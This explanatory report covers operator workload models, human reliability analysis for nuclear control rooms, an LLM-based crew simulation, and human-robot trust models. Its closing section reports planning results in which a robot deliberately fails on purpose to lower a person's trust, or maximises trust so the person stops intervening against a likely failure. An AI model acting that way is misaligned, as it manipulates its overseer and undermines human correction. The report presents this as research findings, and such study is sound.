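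| Obstacles | Robot | Predicted number active | Measured number active | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Bouncing | 2.6 | 2.9 | −13% |
| 35% | Planning | 4.7 | 5.1 | −8% |
| 22% | Bouncing | 3.9 | 3.4 | +17% |
| 22% | Planning | 8.4 | 9.1 | −8% |

These are respectable results for a one-line model of a person. But the predictions rely on activity times recorded in the same races, which a designer wouldn't have before building the robots.

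The formula was less accurate when Olsen and Wood changed the robots' speed. With the fastest bouncing robots, people kept only 1.6 moving, and the calculated interaction figure was 2.53. With the slowest, they kept 4.4 moving, and the figure was 3.51. Using the figure from the fast robots to predict how many slow ones people could keep moving gives 5.4, about 20% too many. Olsen and Wood suggest that people with more robots spend longer monitoring them, choosing which one to help and remembering what it was doing. Interaction time therefore rises with the number of robots, so an estimate based on one or two will tend to overstate how many a person can handle.

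### How IMPRINT adds up workload

The fan-out formula treats all attention alike, so 30 seconds of reading a map counts the same as 30 seconds of listening to the radio. But most people can listen while typing more easily than they can read two screens at once. IMPRINT (the Improved Performance Research Integration Tool), which the US Army uses to estimate workload before a prototype exists, partly accounts for this difference.

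Diane Mitchell (2000), in *Mental Workload and ARL Workload Modeling Tools*, describes the method. It draws on multiple resource theory, in which tasks interfere with each other more when they compete for the same mental resources. An analysis goes roughly as follows:

1. The analyst breaks a mission into tasks, puts them in order and assigns each to a person. Where the order can vary, each branch gets a probability, such as a 10% chance that a drone's video shows something worth reporting.
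2. Each task gets a duration, which the software can draw from a distribution so that it varies between runs.
3. The analyst scores how much seeing, hearing, thinking and acting each task requires, on scales from 0 to 7. For seeing, noticing an image scores 1.0, reading scores 5.9 and continuous scanning scores 7.0.
4. The software simulates the mission and adds up the scores of all the tasks that a person is doing at the same time.
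5. If the total exceeds a threshold set by the analyst, the person counts as overloaded.

Suppose an operator watches video from one drone for 20 seconds, a task that scores 7.0 for seeing and 4.6 for thinking. Twelve seconds in, another drone needs a new route. Typing the route takes 12 seconds and scores 5.9 for seeing, 5.3 for thinking and 7.0 for acting.

| Time | Task | Seeing | Hearing | Thinking | Acting | Total |
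|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 s | Watching video | 7.0 | 0 | 4.6 | 0 | 11.6 |
| 12–20 s | Both | 12.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 7.0 | 29.8 |
| 20–24 s | Typing a route | 5.9 | 0 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 18.2 |

The average workload over the 24 seconds is 18.8, which doesn't show the eight-second peak. The operator is overloaded for those eight seconds if the threshold is 25, but never overloaded if it is 40, a value that Mitchell uses as an example.

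IMPRINT has a simple and an advanced version of this calculation. In the simple version, workload has no effect on performance, so an operator with a total of 60 works as quickly and accurately as one with a total of 6. The advanced version adds a penalty when tasks conflict. Looking at two screens at once would count as a conflict here, and a penalty of 11 points would push the operator over the threshold of 40. The analyst can also choose how an overloaded operator copes, for example by handing a task to a less busy colleague.

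If the operator instead finishes the video task before typing the route, the second drone waits eight seconds. This wait replaces the overload in IMPRINT and counts as queueing time in the fan-out formula. An analyst could estimate how many drones one person can supervise by adding drones to the simulated mission until the overload, or the delays it causes, became unacceptable.

The answer would depend heavily on judgement, because the analyst has to choose the threshold and the demand scores are ratings rather than physical measurements. The original scales came from work on an Army helicopter, and specialists revised some of the values for armoured vehicles. Adding the scores also assumes that 7.0 for seeing is as demanding as 7.0 for typing.

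### Comparing predicted workload with people's ratings

*Assessing Cognitive Workload Prediction Models Using a Continuous Subjective Approach* (Rowan, 2024) compared IMPRINT's predictions with workload ratings from 40 people. The participants used a NASA simulator that had them watch gauges, keep a target centred with a joystick, answer radio calls and manage fuel at the same time. Like drone supervision, this requires people to divide their attention, though it doesn't involve drones.

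Each participant worked through four five-minute periods. The workload was either low or high (for example, 3 radio calls or 12), and the tracking task was either manual or automatic. Once a minute, the researcher said "workload" and participants gave their current workload as a percentage of the most they could handle. The table shows the average of Rowan's figures for each comparison.

| Change | IMPRINT's predicted workload | Workload that people reported |
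|---|---|---|
| From low to high workload | 26.7 to 32.5 (up 22%) | 38.8% to 48.8% (up 26%) |
| From manual to automatic tracking | 41.2 to 18.0 (down 56%) | 50.5% to 37.0% (down 27%) |

IMPRINT correctly predicted the direction of both changes in workload, and its estimate for the busier periods was close. But it predicted that automating the tracking task would reduce workload about twice as much as people reported. This comparison is rough because the two scales have different units and may not have comparable zero points. One plausible explanation for the gap is that people kept monitoring the automatic tracking. Rowan notes that the models did not include the effort of sustained attention.

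Rowan considers the results a validation of the IMPRINT models. The results are good evidence that IMPRINT can rank conditions from easy to hard, but weaker evidence about how much capacity automation frees up, which a designer needs to know before giving an operator more drones. The comparison covers how busy people felt, but not how well they performed.

*A Procedure for Collecting Mental Workload Data During an Experiment* (Mitchell, Abounader and colleagues, 2009) describes an Army experiment in conditions closer to real operations. Six soldiers formed two simulated vehicle crews whose jobs included using unmanned ground vehicles. The researchers paused the missions at intervals and asked the soldiers to rate their workload from 1 ("Nothing to do") to 5 ("Behind on tasks"). They also asked factual questions, such as how many attacks the platoon had faced since the last pause, to see whether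 performance fell when IMPRINT predicted it would.

Matching ratings to particular combinations of tasks is the most useful part of this procedure. A rating of 4 meant that performance on less important tasks was suffering. If soldiers usually gave that rating when IMPRINT's total was around 30, analysts would have a reason to set the threshold there. Six soldiers are too few to establish a threshold, but the same method would work with more.

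### An operator who trusts the drones

Trust affects how often an operator checks a drone and for how long, so neglect time and interaction time depend on the operator as well as the drone. Suppose three operators supervise identical drones, and the first, as in the original example, interacts with each drone for 30 seconds, 10 of them spent checking that it has carried out its last instruction. The second trusts the drones and skips the check, which cuts interaction time to 20 seconds and raises the formula's answer from five drones to seven. The third is wary and spends 20 seconds on the check, which raises interaction time to 40 seconds, and also returns to each drone after 60 seconds instead of 120. The formula then gives 60/40 + 1 = 2.5, or two drones in practice.

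The formula makes an operator who trusts the drones look the most capable, but that operator may be the least safe. With seven drones and 20 seconds for each, the operator gives 180 instructions an hour. If 5% of them go wrong, nobody checks those nine errors an hour. IMPRINT has a similar weakness if the analyst includes a checking task with a fixed duration and probability, because the simulated operator then checks at the same rate however well or badly the drones perform.

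Olsen and Wood found this problem by accident. At first they measured neglect time without users, by putting a robot at a random place in the maze and timing how long it ran before it stopped or reached its goal. The results were consistently too high. Videos showed that people redirected robots early when they saw a dead end ahead, and often gave them short, easy goals because they didn't trust the robots to get around obstacles. Olsen and Goodrich had also noted that distrustful users intervene much sooner, and that the effect of trust needed more study.

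*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting neglect time into how long the robot can actually work alone and how long the person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the actual number falls further below this limit as the gap between ability and estimate grows. In the original example, the drones can fly alone for 120 seconds, which gives a limit of five. An operator who thinks the drones can fly alone for only 60 seconds will return to them twice as often and have time for about three. An operator who overestimates the time at 180 seconds will leave each drone waiting a minute for help.

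This is essentially calibrated trust expressed in seconds. If operators underestimate the drones, better training or a clearer display may raise capacity more than better drones would. Perkins and colleagues found that the two most common older models overestimated fan-out and that their own was more accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) reports the same advantage in a different test setting.

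*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) draws on three experiments and extends the model to people who command robots in groups. Group commands let one person handle more robots but make it harder to monitor and direct each one. The evidence is encouraging, but it seems to come mainly from the researchers who built the model, so an independent test would be valuable.

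Other modellers have simulated the operator's habits. In several simulations that Wang and Kosowski reviewed, the operator sometimes intervenes without a request from a drone, at a rate the modeller sets. A low rate can represent a trusting operator. These simulations also add waiting time when the operator has too much or too little to do, because overloaded and bored people are both slow to notice problems. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) adapts fan-out into a model of overload that changes during the work. A fixed rate of intervention leaves out the feedback between trust and performance. Modelling that feedback requires equations that update trust during the mission.

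### Rules on supervising several drones

In the US, the FAA's Part 107 rules for small drones, in force since 2016, simply limit a remote pilot to one drone at a time. An organisation that wants one person to fly several at once needs a waiver, and has to satisfy the FAA that this can be done safely.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed a separate set of rules, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. The proposal relies on highly automated aircraft and places responsibility mainly on the company, whose staff would oversee flights instead of steering each drone by hand. The company would need good evidence of how much its staff can oversee, which an average workload would not provide.

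In the fan-out formula, drones need attention at evenly spaced times, and in the queueing example, they need it independently of one another, so neither covers an event such as a sudden storm that affects every drone at once. If five drones all need 30 seconds of attention at the same moment, the last one waits two minutes. With 20 drones, it waits nine and a half minutes. The number of drones that one person can safely supervise may therefore depend less on average workload than on whether the drones can land safely by themselves while they wait.

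## Nuclear control rooms: estimating the chance of human error

Engineers who assess a nuclear power station can calculate how often a pump or valve will fail. But many accidents also depend on what the crew does, so they have long needed a comparable estimate of how likely an operator is to make a mistake. The methods for making this estimate are called human reliability analysis.

### From a procedure to a probability

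An analysis starts with a possible accident. In one common type of nuclear power station, hot radioactive water from the reactor flows through thin tubes inside a steam generator, where it boils a separate supply of clean water. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the clean side. The crew has to work out which steam generator is leaking and isolate it, cool the reactor, and lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. The analyst then works roughly as follows:

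1. Split the crew's response into tasks and define failure for each one, such as not isolating the leaking steam generator within a set time.
2. Give each task a base human error probability.
3. Raise or lower it to reflect conditions such as time pressure, training and the quality of the instruments. Analysts call these conditions performance shaping factors.
4. Put the result into the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines failures of equipment and people to estimate how often a serious accident will happen.

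Suppose a tube breaks once in 100 years, and the reactor is damaged only if the crew fails to isolate the leak and a backup system, which has a 1% chance of failing, also fails. If the crew's error probability is 0.001, damage occurs 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.01 times a year, or once in 10 million years. Changing only the crew's error probability, to 0.17, raises the rate to about once in 59,000 years.

### A worked example with SPAR-H

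Industry and regulators widely use a fairly simple method called SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis). Under guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency's analysts decide whether a task involves diagnosis, action or both, rate the performance shaping factors, calculate the error probability, adjust it for dependence on earlier failures, and apply a minimum value. The base error probability is 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action.

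Suppose an operator has to close a valve with barely enough time, under high stress, using a badly designed panel. The method's 2005 manual has eight performance shaping factors, and the three that matter here have these multipliers for an action:

| Factor | Normal conditions | Worse conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | 1 | 10 if barely enough; failure is certain if there is too little |
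| Stress | 1 | 2 if high; 5 if extreme |
| Interface | 1 | 10 if poor; 50 if missing or misleading |

Multiplying gives 0.001 × 10 × 2 × 10 = 0.2. When three or more factors are adverse, the manual requires a correction. If *N* is the base probability and *C* is the product of the multipliers (here 200), then

error probability = *N* × *C* / (*N* × (*C* − 1) + 1) = 0.2 / 1.199 ≈ 0.17.

The correction is needed because simple multiplication can produce a probability greater than 1. If the operator had to make a diagnosis under the same three conditions, multiplying the base probability of 0.01 by 200 would give 2. The corrected figure is 0.67. The formula multiplies the odds of failure (the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding) by *C*, and odds can grow without limit while the probability stays below 1.

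Because the correction starts only at the third adverse factor, adding that factor may hardly change the estimated error probability. An action with barely enough time and a misleading panel has an error probability of 0.001 × 10 × 50 = 0.5. If the operator is also under high stress, the correction applies and the estimate is still 0.5, although high stress is supposed to make errors more likely.

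*The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* points out that the manual does not clearly explain where the multipliers came from. Most go back to an older method called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). An analyst can therefore use the manual to check that a multiplier was applied correctly, but not that a poor panel makes people ten times as likely to fail. Multiplying the factors also assumes they are independent, even though having too little time is a common cause of stress.

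SPAR-H also takes its method for handling dependence from THERP. Dependence means that failing at one task changes the chance of failing at the next. Suppose a person would fail at the second task with probability *p* if nothing had gone wrong before. After a failure at the first task, the probability rises to (1 + 19*p*)/20 for low dependence, (1 + 6*p*)/7 for moderate dependence or (1 + *p*)/2 for high dependence. If *p* is 0.01, the results are about 6%, 15% and 51%. The analyst chooses the level by asking, for example, whether the same crew does both tasks in the same place and close together in time.

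### Testing the estimates on real crews

The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study*, published in 2014, compared such estimates with the performance of 14 licensed crews in a full-scale control room simulator in Halden, Norway. Each crew faced basic and complex versions of two emergencies: a broken steam generator tube and a loss of the water supply to the steam generators. Thirteen teams of analysts from industry, regulators and research organisations used various methods to predict how the crews would perform.

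The study was blind. The crews did not know beforehand what would happen, the researchers who analysed their performance had not seen the predictions, and the group that assessed the predictions reviewed them before learning how the crews had done. This prevented anyone from adjusting a prediction or its interpretation to fit the result.

In the basic version of the tube rupture, all 14 crews identified and isolated the leaking steam generator in time. In the complex version, the radiation readings that would normally help crews identify the generator had failed, and seven of the 14 crews did not identify and isolate it in time. The task and the definition of failure were the same in both versions.

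The analysts' error probabilities for the same tasks varied widely, even though they all had detailed descriptions of the scenarios. A later paper, *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, describes the spread of calculated and experimental results as close to "three digits", presumably a factor of nearly 1,000. Some estimates were too low for the hardest tasks, where the evidence was strongest. Many analyses ranked the tasks in the wrong order of difficulty, and some gave very different tasks error probabilities within a factor of ten of each other. No method consistently gave higher error probabilities than the others, so a regulator can't treat any one method's estimates as a safe upper limit.

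SPAR-H shows how such differences can arise. An analyst who rated the interface in the complex tube rupture as normal would get a 1% chance of a wrong diagnosis, before considering any other factor. A rating of poor would give 10%, and a rating of missing or misleading would give 50%. The last figure matches the crews' performance, but the analyst has to judge which description fits.

Some analysts identified the right problems but did not raise their estimates accordingly. Others paid too little attention to diagnosis because they assumed a good written procedure would lead most crews through the same steps. In the complex version of the water-supply scenario, two of the three water-level readings for the steam generators were wrong. Some crews monitored the levels but were so absorbed in the procedure for restoring the water supply that they did not realise the steam generators were running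 dry. They had enough time, so an analyst who focused on time pressure would have missed the main cause of failure.

The same scenario showed a weakness in how analysts treated dependence between failures. The crews had to start an emergency method of cooling the reactor before the steam generators dried out. Every crew that missed this deadline still started it before the reactor core would have been damaged. Most analysts had used the THERP formulas to predict a much higher chance of this second failure. The NRC suggests that new information and changing conditions can help a crew recover from its first mistake. A formula based on "same crew, same place" leaves out these effects.

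With only 14 crews, the study could detect a high failure rate but could not confirm a very low one. If seven of the 14 fail a task, the true failure rate probably lies between 23% and 77%, which rules out an estimate of 1%. If none fail, the true rate could still be almost 20%, so the study could not check whether SPAR-H's base figure of 0.001 (0.1%) is right. A plant's risk model contains many figures of about that size.

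### Do analysts agree when they use the same method?

The Halden study couldn't separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst, because all but one of the methods had only one team. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) assigned nine teams to four methods, with two or three teams on each. The analysts also visited the plant, watched a crew train in its simulator and interviewed the trainers, which the Halden analysts could not do. Four American crews then went through three scenarios, though a simulator fault stopped one crew from completing one of them.

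The predictions varied less than in the Halden study and mostly followed the observed order of difficulty. The teams that used SPAR-H agreed with each other somewhat less than those that used ASEP, another simple method. Forester and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the overall improvement: some analysts had taken part in both studies, most knew the earlier results, and the plant visits may have helped. The visits also caused some disagreement, because analysts came away from the interviews with different impressions.

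Teams sometimes arrived at similar estimates for different reasons. One expected the crew to misdiagnose the problem, while another expected it to diagnose the problem correctly but carry out the steps badly. Teams also disagreed about when to assume that a crew would correct its own mistake. These differences matter because a plant also uses the analysis to decide what to improve, and better instruments won't help much if the problem is that the steps take too long. They may not matter much if the aim is only to fill in a number in the risk model.

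The US study provides weaker evidence than the Halden study about how well the estimates match real failures, because it had only four crews. Even if all four succeed at a task, the true failure rate could still be about 50%. The US study mainly shows that analysts can apply the same method to the same task and still disagree about both the estimate and the reasons for it.

### What changes when an AI gives advice

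Suppose an AI system in a control room recommends diagnoses and is wrong 5% of the time. If the operator checks each recommendation and misses 10% of the errors, 0.5% of the final diagnoses will be wrong. As in the factory example, this result depends on the check being independent. If the operator instead follows half of the wrong recommendations, the share is 2.5%, so the analyst needs a human error probability that takes the AI's advice into account.

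SPAR-H has no factor for AI advice, and counting the advice as part of the interface, the most obvious choice, gives a misleading answer. An analyst might rate the interface "good" because of the recommendation, a rating that halves the error probability under the manual. By this estimate, the operator would miss only 5% of the AI's errors, and 0.25% of diagnoses would be wrong. Lowering the error probability may be reasonable when the advice is right, but wrong advice should raise it.

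The THERP formulas for dependence come closer. With *p* = 0.10, high dependence gives the operator a 55% chance of missing the AI's error, close to the half in the example, so 2.75% of diagnoses would be wrong. Low dependence gives 14.5%, so only about 0.7% would be wrong. But the usual questions about crew, place and time don't help much in choosing between the two levels, because an AI system isn't a member of the crew, yet its recommendation appears on the operator's screen at the moment of decision. It would be more useful to know whether the operator forms an opinion before seeing the advice and has any other way to check it.

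Errors can also coincide when the operator ignores the AI. Suppose that in 40 of 1,000 events, the AI and the operator both read a faulty sensor. The AI is wrong in all 40, and the operator makes the same mistake in 24. In the other 960 events, the AI is wrong ten times and the operator makes the same mistake once. The AI is again wrong 5% of the time, and 25 of the 1,000 diagnoses, or 2.5%, are wrong after both stages. This is the same total as for the operator who follows half of the wrong advice, even though the advice did not influence this operator.

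The two causes need different remedies. Asking operators to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's would help if they were following the AI too readily. It would not help with the faulty sensor. For that, the plant would need a second source of information that neither the AI nor the operator relies on. To tell the causes apart, testers could give crews correct, incorrect or no advice, each with sound and with faulty instruments. A test with only sound instruments would miss 24 of the 25 errors in the second example.

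### Letting the error probability change during an accident

In a conventional analysis, the analyst rates the conditions once for each task, but conditions change during a real accident. A crew that spends too long on the first step has less time for the next one and may be more stressed by then. Dynamic human reliability analysis uses simulation to recalculate the error probability as events unfold.

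Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has developed a framework for this, called HUNTER (Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability). It can exchange information with other methods and tools. One of its modules evaluates the eight SPAR-H factors for a simulated operator.

In a simplified example, the last two steps of a procedure each have a base error probability of 0.001. In 80% of simulated runs, the crew reaches them with time to spare. In the other 20%, earlier steps have taken too long, and each step's error probability is multiplied by 10 for scarce time and by 2 for high stress, giving 0.02. The average over all runs is 0.0048 per step. An analyst who treated the two steps as independent would square this average and expect the crew to fail at both in 23 of every million runs. In the simulation, the crew fails at both in about 81, because a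 slow start makes both steps harder. This dependence between the steps comes from the simulated course of the accident, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a level for it.

Recalculating the factors does not make the multipliers more accurate, and it can introduce a new error into the estimate. SPAR-H's error probability of 0.001 is meant for a whole action. If a simulation applied it to each of 50 steps in that action, the chance of at least one error would be about 5%. Modellers therefore have to decide how to divide the original probability among the steps, and how many errors the crew would notice and correct.

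The Halden and US studies tested SPAR-H as a fixed calculation made before the event, so their results do not validate a version that changes during it. Using the SPAR-H factors connects HUNTER to established practice but does not test it against people. To do that, researchers would need to simulate the same accident in HUNTER and with real crews, then compare how long each step took and how many crews failed. The times matter because HUNTER could predict the right number of failures from the wrong delays. To include AI advice, researchers would also need to measure how operators respond to right and wrong recommendations, since none of the eight factors covers this.

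### Simulating a whole crew with language models

SPAR-H and HUNTER's SPAR-H module rate the conditions that affect an operator but do not reproduce what crew members say to each other. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) argues that crews often fail through their interactions, for example when a junior operator keeps quiet or everyone accepts the supervisor's mistaken explanation. It simulates these conversations with DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model.

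The model plays three people of different rank, each with a written description of their knowledge, duties, authority and typical behaviour under stress. In each round, the software announces what has happened in the plant, and the three speak in order of seniority after reading everything said so far. Afterwards, the same model scores the conversation on five measures:

- how long the crew takes to reach the right diagnosis or response;
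- the share of decisions about procedures that are wrong;
- the share of concerns that go unspoken or are ignored;
- whether pressure from the senior person reaches the most junior;
- how firmly the crew holds on to a wrong explanation.

Xiao and colleagues tested the system on two historical accidents. At Three Mile Island in the US in 1979, the crew misunderstood the state of the reactor for about 138 minutes. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators under a forceful deputy chief engineer continued a dangerous test until the reactor exploded. A simulated run passed if it met every criterion they had set for that accident, such as a delay of 100 to 170 minutes for Three Mile Island.

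| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 30 | 20 |
| Runs with a complete set of scores | 23 | 19 |
| Runs that passed | 10 | 10 |
| Time to the right diagnosis or response | 130 to 140 minutes | Never reached |
| Concerns unspoken or ignored | 100% in every run | 100% in every run |
| Wrong decisions about procedures | 0% to 100%, depending on the run | 0% to 100%, depending on the run |

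The simulated delay at Three Mile Island is close to the real one partly because a hidden moderator, a fourth role for the language model, had information about how long the real crew had taken. The moderator reviewed every round, checked whether each character was behaving as the real person had at that stage of the accident and, if not, sent a private instruction for the next round. It stepped in most often when the evidence against the crew's explanation was strongest. In early trials without the moderator, the simulated operators often found the right diagnosis much sooner than the real crew. The 138-minute target is also less precise than it seems, because each round represents ten minutes.

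Xiao and colleagues defend the moderator as a substitute for the unseen pressures on real operators, such as workplace norms and deference to superiors. But the moderator follows the historical record, and the real pressures did not include knowledge of how the accident would end. An analyst predicting a future accident would have no such record for the moderator to follow. The early trials may be more useful, because they suggest that without the moderator this model simulates operators who are too good at diagnosis. A risk assessment based on these simulated operators would be too optimistic.

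The pass rates are also hard to interpret. Every complete run met all the other criteria, so the pass rate shows only how often the score for wrong decisions about procedures fell within the accepted range. Xiao and colleagues blame the scoring, because the conversations seemed similar in runs that passed and runs that failed, and they regard the pass rates as a lower limit on how realistic the simulation is. They may be right that the score is unreliable, but then it can't show that the passing runs were realistic either. The score for suppressed concerns never varied from 100%, so it can't distinguish a crew that communicates badly from one that communicates well. The character descriptions had also specified in advance how much the characters deferred to authority.

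Xiao and colleagues compared the simulation only with these two accidents, not with crews working in a simulator. They used a single language model and acknowledge that others might behave differently. Both accidents are famous, so the model's training data almost certainly included accounts of them, and the model may have been recalling the outcome as well as simulating it.

A better test of such a system could follow the design of the Halden study. Researchers could write a new accident scenario, run it with real crews and keep the results secret. They would then run it with simulated crews and no moderator, and compare the failure rates of the two groups. If half of the real crews missed a diagnosis and almost all of the simulated ones got it right, the simulation would be unsuitable for estimating human error, however realistic its conversations sounded.

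## Human-robot teams: modelling trust as it changes

HUNTER, the nuclear simulation, can raise a simulated operator's chance of error as time runs short, but problems in the plant don't change how much the operator trusts the equipment. Real operators tend to trust a machine less after it fails, and to step in sooner next time. To reproduce this, an operator model needs one rule for how experience changes trust and another for how trust changes what the operator does.

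### Faults in a simulated pasteurisation plant

Much of the early evidence comes from experiments John Lee and Neville Moray ran in the early 1990s. Participants operated a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers, and could take over from any of them by hand. They rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant manually while the researchers introduced faults.

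Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that a fault affected trust over several trials. Lee and See report in their review, *Trust in automation*, that the largest effect came immediately and the rest followed gradually. After a brief fault, trust fell and then recovered. If the fault continued, trust fell until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it.

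A simple equation produces this pattern. After each trial, trust moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the level that the machine's current performance would support in the long run. Suppose trust is 80 out of 100, a fault lowers the supported level to 40, and the fraction is one half. Trust then falls to 60, 50 and 45 over the next three trials. If engineers repair the fault, trust in the equation returns to 80, but in the experiments trust did not recover fully. Lee and See suggest this was because operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see the automatic controller working properly.

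People weighed their trust in the controllers against confidence in their own skill when choosing which to use. In his second experiment, Lee combined trust, self-confidence and each person's bias towards manual or automatic control in a statistical model. It accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers, and it held up in a third experiment with different faults. The fit is close, but the biases came from the same people's behaviour, so the figures are weaker evidence of how well the model would predict someone new.

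Small differences in trust can also grow. Suppose one operator's trust is 52, another's is 48, and both rate their own skill at 50. The first leaves the controller running, sees it work and trusts it more, while the second takes over and learns nothing new about it. Lee and See think this feedback may explain why people's trust in the same automation differs so much.

### Counting successes and failures

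Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, model trust with two running totals. The robot's successes add to one and its failures add to the other, and trust is the success total divided by the sum of both. The starting totals represent the person's first impression. A failure can add more than a success, because bad experiences usually change trust more than good ones do.

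Suppose a person starts with totals of 8 and 2, each success adds 1, and each failure adds 4. The robot succeeds ten times and then fails once.

| | Success total | Failure total | Trust | Robot's record | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 | None yet | |
| After ten successes | 18 | 2 | 0.90 | 10/10 = 1.00 | −0.10 |
| After one failure | 18 | 6 | 0.75 | 10/11 = 0.91 | −0.16 |

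Calibration error is trust minus the robot's success rate. The negative values mean that this person trusts the robot too little, and the failure widened the gap. One failure outweighed ten successes, and the robot would need another 36 successes in a row to bring trust back to 0.90. The same failure would lower trust less if it came later. After 100 successes, it would reduce trust only from 0.98 to 0.95.

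With more experience, trust settles at a level that no longer depends on the first impression. If *r* is the robot's reliability and *w*ₛ and *w*_f are the weights of a success and a failure, that level is

trust = *r* *w*ₛ / (*r* *w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) *w*_f).

With the example weights, this is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4) = 0.69 for a robot that succeeds 90% of the time. Under this rule, a person who gives failures extra weight will undertrust an imperfect robot however long they work with it.

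A calibration error calculated from only a few trials may be wrong. A robot that has succeeded in 10 of 11 attempts could have a true reliability of anywhere from about 59% to almost 100%, so a trust level of 0.75 might be right. Testers should use the reliability from a much longer series of trials if they have one. They should also drop the minus signs before averaging over a group, because otherwise one person at −0.16 and another at +0.16 would look perfectly calibrated. A harder problem is that a trust rating of 0.75 may not mean the person expects the robot to succeed 75% of the time. In the experiment that Guo and Yang used to test their model, participants rated the machine's reliability separately from their trust in it.

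In that experiment, 39 people supervised four simulated drones and controlled them with a joystick. The drones flagged possible threats in their images with 70%, 80% or 90% reliability, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To test the model, Guo and Yang set one person aside, learned the typical starting totals and weights from the other 38, and predicted the trust of the person left out. They repeated this for all 39. Each time, they gave the model the left-out person's ratings for the first ten trials and one rating in every ten after that.

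Guo and Yang's model had a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a time-series model from Lee and Moray and 0.139 for a third model, Optimo. The comparison put Optimo at a slight disadvantage, because it normally also uses information about when people intervene. With a rating every 25 trials, the error of Guo and Yang's model rose to 0.085. The model therefore works best with frequent trust ratings, which are easier to get in a laboratory than from soldiers in a field test. Guo and Yang compared it only with these two models, and not with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that trust stays at the last rating until the next one. This might have done quite well, because many participants' trust settled after the early trials.

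The model also failed for some people. Guo and Yang sorted participants into three types: those whose trust followed the robot's performance and then settled, "oscillators" whose trust kept swinging, and "disbelievers" whose trust stayed low however the robot performed. Four participants reported very low trust almost throughout. Because the model counts successes, it cannot represent well people whose trust does not rise when the robot succeeds.

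### A robot that plans around hidden trust

A trust rating is useful in a simulation only if it helps predict what people do. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) links trust ratings to people's actions in a task where a person and a robot clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot reaches for an object, and the person either lets it continue or takes over. The team scores points as follows.

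| | Each bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot chooses its actions with a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for planning a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. The method needs five ingredients:

- The state consists of the objects left on the table, which the robot can see, and the person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7, which it cannot.
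- The robot's possible actions are to reach for any of the remaining objects.
- The observation that reveals something about trust is whether the person takes over.
- A rule fitted to human data gives the probability of each new trust level after a success, a failure or a takeover.
- The rewards are the points in the table.

The software keeps a probability for each trust level and revises it whenever the person acts. It then chooses the robot action expected to give the best total result over the rest of the task, taking into account how that action will affect later trust.

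Chen and colleagues assume that trust affects how likely a person thinks the robot is to succeed. If that belief is *b*, the expected score for letting the robot take the glass is 3*b* − 9(1 − *b*), and an S-shaped curve converts this score into a probability of staying put. In an invented example, a trusting person who puts the robot's chance of success at 90% expects to gain 1.8 points and stays put 86% of the time, while a wary person who puts it at 60% expects to lose 1.8 points and stays put 14% of the time. If the robot starts with equal probabilities for the two types and the person lets it take the glass, the probability that the person is trusting rises from 50% to 86%. The person's choice reveals less about trust when dropping the object loses fewer points. With a bottle, the same calculation gives only 52%, because people have little reason to stop the robot whether they trust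 it or not.

Chen and colleagues fitted the rules to data from 222 of the 231 people they recruited online. Participants watched videos of the robot reaching for objects, chose whether to take over, and answered four questions about their trust after each object. Trust rose after successes, fell after failures, and stayed level or fell slightly when the person took over.

Next they compared the trust-aware robot with one that ignored trust and started with the most valuable object, the glass. The trust-aware robot started with the bottles and left the glass until trust was higher. The trial included 201 people online and 20 with a real robot arm, split about evenly between the two robots. Both robots always succeeded, but teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly higher because people took over less often. Online, the takeover rate was 54% lower for the can and 31% lower for the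 glass. With the real arm, nobody took over the can, and the rate for the glass was 71% lower.

These results are good evidence that order matters, but weaker evidence that a robot needs to estimate trust. Chen and colleagues did not test a robot that always handled the bottles first without estimating trust, and such a robot might have done just as well. Average trust also differed little between the two groups. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to early successes having a larger effect on trust.

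Chen and colleagues computed two plans, one to maximise the team's score and the other to maximise trust. They allowed the robot to fail on purpose and cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3 points. The most surprising result came when they assumed the robot would drop the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try then loses the team 7.8 points on average, so the person should take over, but a robot that maximises trust makes the person less likely to do so.

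In the score-maximising plan, the robot reaches for the can first to see whether the person stops it. If the person doesn't, the robot drops bottles on purpose to lower the person's trust before it reaches for the glass. Dropping all three bottles loses at most 0.9 points, so it is worth doing if it makes the person about 12 percentage points more likely to take over the glass. The trust-maximising plan starts with the glass, when trust is lowest and a failure damages it least, and then builds trust with the other objects. In 10,000 simulated runs of each plan, the score-maximising plan averaged −1.36 points and the trust-maximising plan −1.65.

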